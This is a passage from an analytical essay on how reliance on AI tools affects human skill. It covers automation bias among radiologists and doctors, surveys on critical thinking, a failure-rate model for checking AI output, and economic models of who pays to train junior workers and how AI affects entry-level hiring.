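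Without the readers as a comparison, nobody could tell whether the questioners gained from the explanations or just from the extra time. Extra time may also explain part of the result in Oertel's experiment, where people spent ten minutes longer with the programs they wrote by hand.

Three months later, the programmers would have to predict the effect of a change, find a planted fault, add a feature and explain why certain rules exist. They should have the code open, and do half the tasks with the agent and half without it. If the questioners did as well as the programmers who wrote the code, and spent no more time overall, then having code explained could replace writing it for changes of that kind. If they did as well on everything except explaining the rules, the company could still have the agent write the code, but someone would have to make the decisions and write them down before it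 started. If they did worse even with the agent's help, that would support Naur, whose claim was about systems of 200,000 lines and can't be settled with 25-minute exercises.

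## Checking AI output when one's own skill is fading

The wholesaler's developer wrote programs by hand for years before she had a coding agent, so she has a fair chance of noticing a bad refund rule if she reads the code closely. After five years of approving the agent's changes, she may be less likely to notice one. If so, she would find fewer mistakes, conclude that the agent makes fewer, and approve more of its work without reading it, which would leave her with even less practice.

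Overreliance and deskilling could feed each other in this way, but researchers have tested some of the steps much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who accept AI output do less of the work themselves | True almost by definition, though customer support agents with suggested replies still wrote many of their own |
| Less practice lowers unaided skill | Good evidence from pilots and from people retested after training; studies of endoscopists who use AI disagree |
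| People with less skill catch fewer of the AI's mistakes | Experiments compare novices with experts, not the same people before and after their skill fades |
| People who catch fewer mistakes trust the AI more and check less | Conjecture; in one survey, people who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking |
| The steps form a loop that gets worse over time | Conjecture; the Finnish accountants come closest |

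Spotting a mistake is often easier than doing the work. A lawyer who hasn't drafted a contract for years will still notice the wrong client's name, but she is less likely to notice that a price clause has no upper limit, because she has to think of something that isn't on the page.

Frequent, obvious errors can break the loop by keeping people alert, so the loop is more likely with a tool that is usually right.

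### Radiologists who saw wrong marks

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they thought came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

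| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so those cases alone couldn't have distinguished novices from experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still erred more than half the time. Skill does seem to give some protection against a tool's mistakes. But an expert whose skill has faded differs from a novice, because she may read scans more slowly than she used to and still remember what a cancer looks like.

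The results probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Correct suggestions may also have raised scores above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. If so, only part of the gap between the columns is harm from wrong suggestions.

A radiologist can examine a wrong mark, but a cancer that the AI tool misses has no mark to prompt a closer look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of both kinds of error by Yan Chen and colleagues. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with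 the tool.

The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. Where it had marked healthy tissue, the share of cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone, but only two did so with the tool, even though it showed three marks. Readers weren't simply obeying the marks, and may have been reassured by their low scores, which were all 35% or lower.

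The readers also looked at the missed cancers slightly less, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain four or five more missed cancers. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI mistakes. But the order of the readings is unlikely to explain the drop, since seeing the images a second time should, if anything, have helped.

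Results from real screening are more reassuring. In the Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group without AI. These include cancers that radiologists overlooked. If the software caused radiologists to miss some cancers, it helped them find at least as many others.

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly ordinary deference to a source that seems more knowledgeable.

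### Doctors trained to question AI

Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

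Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors who saw planted errors were right about 62% of the time on the other three. That would mean they resisted or never consulted the wrong advice more often than they followed it. But a drop from about 90% to 62% is a lot for people who had just learned to be critical.

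Every doctor had taken the course, so the study can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled.

The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Accuracy was 5 points higher with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but neither increase was statistically significant.

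Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors. But the step-by-step answers were also right more often than the plain diagnoses (80% of cases compared with 75%), so better advice may account for part of the 7-point difference between the two groups. Researchers could isolate the effect of explanations by giving every doctor the same diagnoses, right and wrong, and varying only the explanation.

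*Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that AI output is harder to check when checking it takes much the same reasoning as producing it. A radiologist can check a box drawn on a scan by looking inside it, but has to reason through the case to check a diagnosis. If that is right, a fading skill does more harm when the tool supplies a conclusion than when it marks something to look at. Most of what office workers get from generative AI is closer to a conclusion.

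### What people report about their own checking

Outside medicine, most of the evidence comes from surveys. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe three occasions when they had used it. The 936 usable examples ranged from writing code to preparing a leaflet for diabetic patients. People said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

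People were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do it. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would lower the probability for an average task from 59% to about 42%. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. We would expect this pattern if people with fading skills checked AI output less.

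One would also expect it from sensible people. Someone may trust AI to tidy up an email because it does that well, and so see little need to check the result. Fifty-five participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Others had reasons unrelated to skill. A sales representative with a daily quota had no time to think about the AI's answers, and someone who wrote marketing pages left the checking to another part of the team. Fifty-eight participants did describe difficulty in judging the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject, but they may never have known it.

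*Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) presented Lee and colleagues' survey as evidence of atrophy. The article quotes a passage from their paper about automation leaving people "atrophied and unprepared", but that passage summarizes Bainbridge's 1983 argument and isn't a finding. Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's skill or follow anyone over time. They say their analysis doesn't establish causation, and that participants sometimes confused making less effort with thinking less critically.

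Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. In a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom, those who used AI more had lower scores for critical thinking. Gerlich mentions the Halpern assessment, an established test in which people analyse arguments and solve realistic problems. But in the questionnaire in the paper's appendix, people rate themselves instead of solving problems. They report how often they compare sources, how confident they are at recognising fake news and how often they reflect on their own biases. Careful thinkers who notice their own lapses could therefore score lower than careless thinkers who don't.

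The numbers are also hard to interpret. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and the next gives it as −0.68. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a duplicated table but didn't explain this difference. Gerlich recruited people through social media, and nearly half reported having a doctorate, so the sample doesn't resemble the British public. Younger people used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, but they might have rated it lower even before AI existed.

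*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. But the surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who weren't all the same people, so the rise may partly reflect who took part. The study had no comparison group or significance tests.

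It did include four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest, a simple percentage, and 47.8% on the hardest, which involved finding the best solution under several constraints. These figures compare different problems, so they don't measure a decline over the six months.

The most useful result is about how well people judge their own checking. On the hardest problem, about 82% thought ChatGPT's solution was correct and about 68% thought they could prove it, but fewer than half of the answers were right. The percentages may not cover exactly the same people, because only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution. Still, if people misjudge a problem they have just worked on by that much, their general impressions of how critically they think are a poor measure of skill.

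None of these surveys tested the same people's ability more than once alongside a comparison group, so they can't show atrophy. A correlation could equally arise because people who dislike checking things are more inclined to use AI. Self-reports could be wrong in either direction, since some people may mistake saved effort for lost ability and others may lose ability without noticing, as the pilots who overrated their flying did.

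### A worked example

Suppose a worker uses AI for every task, and a task counts as a failure if the final result is wrong. The AI is unavailable for a share u of tasks, which the worker then does alone and gets right with probability S. When the AI is available, it makes a mistake with probability e, and the worker catches a share c of those mistakes. The failure rate is

failure = u(1 − S) + (1 − u)·e·(1 − c)

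The first term covers tasks that go wrong while the AI is unavailable, and the second covers AI mistakes that nobody catches. In an example with invented figures, the AI is unavailable 1% of the time and wrong 5% of the time.

| Worker | Failures while AI is down | Uncaught AI mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with AI (S = 0.9, c = 0.6) | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Faded, with AI (S = 0.7, c = 0.3) | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
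| Skilled, without AI (S = 0.9) | – | – | 10% |

A worker whose skill has faded still fails far less often with AI than a skilled worker does without it, so a manager who compares this year's 3.8% failure rate with the old 10% will be pleased. But a worker who had kept her skill would have failed only 2.1% of the time with the same tool, so the lost skill has cancelled about a fifth of the possible improvement.

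Nearly all of that increase in failures depends on the assumption that a worker whose skill has faded catches fewer mistakes. If her unaided skill fell to 0.7 but she still caught 60% of the AI's errors, her failure rate would be 2.3%, barely worse than before. The mammogram experiment gives some support for assuming a large difference in how many errors workers catch, since the most experienced radiologists resisted 46% of the wrong suggestions and the least experienced 20%. But it compared people at different career stages, so nobody has directly tested the assumption that matters most in the calculation.

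The averages also don't show how the failures are spread. AI that is unavailable 1% of the time might be down for two or three whole working days a year. On such a day, a team whose skills have faded gets 30 out of 100 tasks wrong instead of 10. If the work can wait until the AI is back, u is effectively zero.

### If AI makes fewer mistakes

The next table varies only the AI's error rate. Its last two columns show how many more tasks the faded worker gets wrong than the skilled one, and how much of that difference comes from AI outages.

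| AI error rate (e) | Skilled, with AI | Faded, with AI | Extra failures per 100,000 tasks | Share due to AI being down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 6,140 | 3% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1,685 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.99% | 497 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.37% | 230 | 87% |

If the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time, the worker whose skill has faded would do worse with it than a skilled person would without it. As the AI improves, losing the skill matters less, and the reason to keep the skill changes. At an error rate of 5%, the worker needs it mostly to check the AI's output, but at 0.1% she needs it mostly for days when the AI is down, so a reliable backup system might do more good than a refresher course.

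The case against human checking is stronger than the table suggests, because the formula assumes that checkers never spoil a correct answer. Let f be the share of correct answers that a checker wrongly changes. Checking then does more good than harm only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

When 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, the skilled worker's checking becomes useless if she wrongly changes more than about 1 in 32 of the correct ones. When 0.1% are wrong, the limit is about 1 in 1,700, and few people could stay below that in work that requires judgement.

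People sometimes override good answers from AI. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why the doctors gained so little, but they may have written poor prompts or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a doctor who overrules one on a written case is now probably even more likely to be wrong. On a ward, however, someone still has to examine the patient and decide what to tell the model.

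The argument for keeping a human check is that the few mistakes a better AI still makes may be the worst ones. Suppose that across 10,000 contracts an AI makes 500 mistakes that cost $200 each on average, or $100,000 in total. A better version makes only ten, but they are in clauses like the uncapped timber price and cost $10,000 each. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 0.1%, but the total cost is still $100,000.

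This would happen if developers removed the common, obvious mistakes first and left the strange ones. It is far from certain, because developers also have good reason to work hardest on the mistakes that do the most damage. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much damage errors do, as well as how many there are.

Rare mistakes may also be harder to catch. A worker who reviews 50 documents a day sees two or three mistakes a day at an error rate of 5%, but only one every 20 working days at 0.1%. She gets little practice at spotting them and has good reason to expect the next document to be fine. The catch rate c would then fall along with the error rate e, though the table holds c fixed. Telling her to check more carefully would achieve little in that case. It would make more sense to have her look closely at only the few clauses that could ruin a client.

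Even a skilled professional can't detect some AI failures by checking one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one false alert can't tell from it whether false alerts are rare or common, and a missed case produces no alert to question. The hospitals needed someone to determine which patients had sepsis without relying on the model, then count the model's mistakes across many patients.

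## Who pays to keep skills alive

The hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model needed people who could recognise sepsis without it. Learning to do this takes years of practice, and an employer can have good reasons not to pay for that practice.

The wholesaler's graduate has never built a sales forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that letting him build forecasts by hand for a year would cost the firm $30,000 in lost output, because he is slower than the AI tool and someone has to correct his work. The skill he gained would be worth $50,000, but the firm expects to keep only $20,000 of that value because he might leave for a competitor or need a raise to stay.

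| | Cost | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $30,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| The graduate and his later employers | $0 | $30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Everyone together | $30,000 | $50,000 | +$20,000 |

The firm doesn't train the graduate, even though training him would leave everyone involved better off by a combined $20,000. This happens without anyone making a mistake. He also has no reason to practise on his own initiative, because his manager judges him on this month's forecast.

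The problem is older than AI. *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, traces it to Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach skills that a rival can hire away. Employers usually got around this by giving juniors work that earned money while it taught them. A law firm, for example, could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At the wholesaler, the graduate's handmade forecasts might have cost only $15,000 before the tool arrived, because the alternative was an expensive senior analyst. The firm expected to keep $20,000, so training him was profitable. The tool doubled the cost of training but didn't change the skill's value.

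The graduate could cover the firm's $10,000 loss by accepting a lower salary for the year, which would be a good deal if he expects to collect most of the $30,000 himself. But he has rent to pay, and a bank may be reluctant to lend to him because it can't repossess a skill if he defaults. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions that trainees could instead agree to work for lower pay after their training. That arrangement needs a contract that stops them from leaving as soon as they are trained.

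A profession could charge every firm a levy and give the money to firms that train people, so that firms that hire trained people help pay for the training. It could also require some unaided work for a licence, which clients would pay for through higher fees. Neither would work for sales forecasters, who have no professional body with the power to impose a levy or require a licence.

The state could offer a grant of slightly over $10,000, but it can't easily tell which firms would have trained someone anyway. If half of the firms that take the grant would have, the state spends more than $20,000 for each additional trainee.

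### When AI makes an apprenticeship unprofitable

Several economists have modelled how AI affects this bargain. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) starts from an apprentice who can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so she provides cheap labour in return. AI does the simple work she used to offer, but it also makes fully trained people more productive, so there is more for her to learn. Training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a trained person with AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone.

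A simplified version of the bargain shows where that number comes from. A trained lawyer produces 100 a year. Her trainee works for nothing but can leave at any time and earn whatever she is able to produce. The lawyer keeps her by teaching gradually, so that staying for the rest of the training is always worth as much as leaving. At an interest rate of 10%, the trainee's output then has to grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously. If training lasts T years, her work is worth this much to the lawyer in today's money:

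T × 100 × e^(−0.1T)

A longer apprenticeship gives the lawyer more years of free work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. The most profitable length is 10 years, with the trainee starting at 100/e, or about 37. AI that produces less than 37 on its own doesn't change this. If it produces more, the trainee has to start at the AI's level, because she could earn that much by using it without any training.

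| AI alone produces | Trained lawyer's output divided by AI's | Length of training | Value to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 368 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 5.1 years | 306 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 1.1 years | 95 |

If it costs 100 to recruit a trainee and get her started, the lawyer stops training people in the last case. But training can become more profitable even when the ratio falls below e. Suppose AI alone produces 75 and also raises a trained lawyer's output to 150. The ratio is only 2, yet training now lasts about seven years and is worth 520 to the lawyer providing it, more than before AI.

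The ratio is also hard to measure. Garicano and Rayo compare the graduate to AI working alone, while another version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the graduate to a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. The two baselines should be close in theory, but a firm would have to estimate either one while the AI keeps improving.

### Fewer places with the best teachers

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that skill can suffer even if no entry-level jobs disappear. In its model, people spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice learns by working beside an expert and ends up equally skilled. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. The best experts attract more applicants than they need, even at a wage of zero.

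Suppose ten leading lawyers each employ ten novices. AI takes over some of the routine work, so each leading lawyer needs only six. The other 40 novices find jobs with less capable lawyers, who can now afford to hire. Total output rises at first, because AI does the routine work and more lawyers are in business. But the next generation has only 60 lawyers trained by leading lawyers instead of 100, and those 60 pass on what they know to fewer people.

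The opposite happens if AI saves the leading lawyers enough time to take on more work. With twice as many cases and six novices on each, a lawyer would train 12 people instead of ten. In Ide's model, AI therefore slows the growth of skill when it moves novices away from the best experts faster than it lets those experts take on more work.

Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but has only anecdotal evidence that graduates are going to smaller firms. The assumption that novices fully match their teachers also favors famous firms, since a junior at a smaller firm may get more interesting work.

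### Careers that pay too late

Both of those models depend on novices being unable to pay for training. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) removes that obstacle. In its model, everyone can borrow, markets work perfectly, and people choose between a career that requires experience and a job that doesn't. Automating junior tasks can still leave the country poorer in the long run.

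The reason is that the loss in pay comes before the gain. Under their wage formula, if a junior earns $40,000 and a senior $60,000, automation that is 10% cheaper than the junior lowers junior pay to $36,000 and raises senior pay to about $64,370. These changes nearly cancel out over a career, but the $4,000 lost early, if invested for 20 years at just 0.5% a year, would have grown to about $4,420, more than the later gain of about $4,370. The career becomes less attractive, so fewer people enter it, and eventually there are fewer experienced workers.

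Losing experienced workers lowers output only when automation saves little money, because large savings outweigh the loss. Preventing the loss also hurts somebody, since people who are already senior get the higher pay without first having worked for the lower pay.

Asriyan and colleagues find some support in American data on robots. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, and their workforces became older. Office AI may have different effects, partly because, unlike robots, it can answer junior workers' questions.

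### Two possible futures for the same economy

The wholesaler ignores the value of the graduate's skill to his next employer. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which every firm does this. In the model, workers learn faster when people do more kinds of task, and they eventually become managers. Managers use AI to create new kinds of work, which gives juniors more to learn from, but firms also use AI to do existing tasks, which gives juniors less.

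If people learn enough from their work, the same economy can settle in either of two states. In one, firms automate little, juniors learn a lot, and cheaper AI helps skilled managers create still more work. In the other, firms automate heavily and cheaper AI pushes learning toward zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Workers bear nearly all the loss from the trap, while firms earn about the same profit in both states and so have little reason to leave it.

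A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks for workers. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising spending on creating new ones. This would be hard to administer, because a tax office would have to decide whether a firm that buys one AI subscription is using it to replace an analyst or to invent a new service.

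### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A person who works hard on a case learns about both and adds a little to what everyone knows. The paper argues that when AI agents give good advice about the case, people make less effort. Each decision improves, but people add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes.

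General knowledge can disappear in this model if people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% smaller reward makes people cut their effort by about a third. Above that threshold, collapse is certain once AI advice is accurate enough. With less accurate AI, it happens only if the community starts with too little knowledge. Below the threshold, better AI still reduces general knowledge but can't make it collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues note that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less responsive, which is an argument for letting professions impose them.

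The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although the paper cites AI's part in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI produces some knowledge without human effort, general knowledge falls but doesn't vanish. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so no older people are around to teach the young. Robbins argues that including them would change the main results.

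A summary from the MIT Stone Center derives a drastic policy from the model: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Doctors and patients would immediately get deliberately worse advice. There is too little evidence for the predicted collapse to justify this, because it rests on equations with an elasticity that nobody has measured for this purpose.

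In the basic form of all five models, people learn from experts, from their own work or from shared human knowledge, but never from AI. The evidence from customer support agents who stayed faster during outages suggests that this omission is important. A tool that passes on the best agents' habits could partly fill the role of the famous mentor in Ide's model.

### Entry-level hiring

If AI makes juniors less profitable to train, firms should hire fewer of them in jobs that AI can do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds this pattern in records from the American payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19%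 lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

The employment gap among young workers comes mostly from firms hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge and rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice.

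Fortune (2026) lists high interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic as other possible causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, and after accounting for interest rates and remote work. The gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

They are careful not to call the gap an effect of AI, though. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was in wide use. When they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on their choice of method.

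In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey to compare graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, since graduates always have more trouble finding work in those months. Unemployment didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

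Both results could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now manages a shop is employed but isn't learning to program. The problem may also be smaller than it appears in the payroll records.

French data show a similar split. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Yet total employment at firms that say they use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. The French Treasury also sees a slowdown in young people's employment, but warns that some companies blame AI for redundancies they wanted for other reasons.

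Executives who run companies that profit from AI have conflicting opinions about whether it will reduce jobs. Fairlie and Wu quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

Hiring figures show how many young people get the chance to learn a trade, not how skilled they become. A junior who is hired may still learn little if AI does most of their work.

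### Recruiters on what they lost and gained

Recruiters have noticed changes in both directions. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about using generative AI to write job descriptions, screen applicants and summarise interviews.

Some recruiters had become reluctant to do work that used to be routine. One said of reading résumés by hand, "It's like you're reading a book." Another used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she would have known much more if someone had trained her. A recruiter in her first years of work worried that she couldn't do her job without ChatGPT, and was trying to rely on it less. Her case seems closer to never-skilling than deskilling, since she may never have learned to work without it.

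A director described a team that used an AI-written scoring sheet without reading it closely. The seventh item was irrelevant to the job, and the team noticed only after it had affected the candidates' rankings. The team relied too much on the AI, but that doesn't show that anyone had lost the ability to write a scoring sheet.

Some recruiters also learned from using ChatGPT. One had it write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and she can now write one common type of formula herself. The recruiter who used it for screening questions also had it explain technical job descriptions in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates.

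These are impressions from people who agreed to be interviewed, and Surati and colleagues didn't test anyone's skills. To get candid answers, they worded their question to make deskilling seem normal, which may have encouraged people to report it. The interviews are more informative about incentives. One recruiter's company had set a corporate goal for the next year of using AI to be more productive. That goal gives a recruiter a reason not to spend an afternoon reading résumés by hand.

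### Remedies at work

Employers can do several things short of giving up AI, but few of them have direct evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Slower or worse work at those times | A proposal for AI users, with indirect support from studies of practice |
| Guidance to fly by hand | Extra effort for the crew | In use; pilots with more recent practice fly better, but that doesn't test the guidance |
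| Separate audits of assisted and unaided work | Time spent on tests | Airlines test pilots regularly; a proposal for most office work |
| Software that asks for the user's answer first | Time on every case | Some support from an experiment with students; a proposal for recruiters |
| Explaining code before merging it | Authors' and reviewers' time | A proposal |

The amount of output lost to scheduled practice depends on the job. If AI doubles an analyst's output, working one day a week without it reduces her weekly output by a tenth, and working two days without it reduces it by a fifth. In the simple model of practice and decay, with the faster rate of decay, her skill settles at 0.67 with one day of practice a week and 0.80 with two. A firm that needs her only to spot bad forecasts might find one day enough.

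In medicine, keeping skills alive by working without AI could put patients at risk. In the colonoscopy trials, doctors found adenomas in eight more patients per hundred when they had AI, so on a day without it, about eight more per hundred could leave with an undetected adenoma. The practice sessions without AI that the letter writers suggested for endoscopists would need to avoid this risk. Doctors could safely practise searching for adenomas on recorded examinations, but they couldn't practise moving the camera that way.

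Aviation has gone furthest in keeping skills alive. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. This looks sensible given that the short-haul pilots, who landed often, flew accurately. But most of the pilots in Casner's study already switched off the autopilot now and then, and their trouble was with navigation. Practice has to include the skills that fade, which may not be the ones people think to maintain.

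An employer can use an audit to find out which parts those are. The wholesaler could test its analysts' forecasting twice a year, with and without the tool. A clinic that switches its software off on some days can make the same comparison from records it already keeps. But an audit only detects a loss, and someone still has to pay for the practice that would reverse it. If competitors see the scores, they can also tell which analysts are worth hiring, which gives an employer another reason not to run audits unless a regulator or an insurer insists.

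Surati and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, "intentional friction", such as making recruiters explain their judgement of a candidate before they see what the AI wrote. The closest evidence is an experiment by Kumar and others in which students learned more if they tried a problem before seeing a model's answer, though the study of the guided tutor in Turkey suggests that withholding answers may only prevent a loss. The explanations also take time. A recruiter who spends one minute on each of 200 applications needs more than three hours, which may be most of the time the AI saved. Asking for an explanation only for the final ten candidates, or for a random sample, would take less time.

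A software team could require contributors to explain their changes before the changes go into the live program. Current rules at large projects cover the use of AI instead. According to Michels and colleagues, the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted code, and the Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions. A label shows reviewers where the code came from, but not how well the contributor understands it.

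A written explanation wouldn't settle the matter either, because the AI can write that too. A colleague would have to ask questions in person, such as how much a shop gets back if it cancels three of the ten chairs it ordered. Michels and colleagues also cite measurements from development teams in which time spent on code review had risen by 441%, so reviewers may have little time for such conversations. A team could reserve these conversations for code that handles money, security or customers' data, and give the rest an ordinary review.
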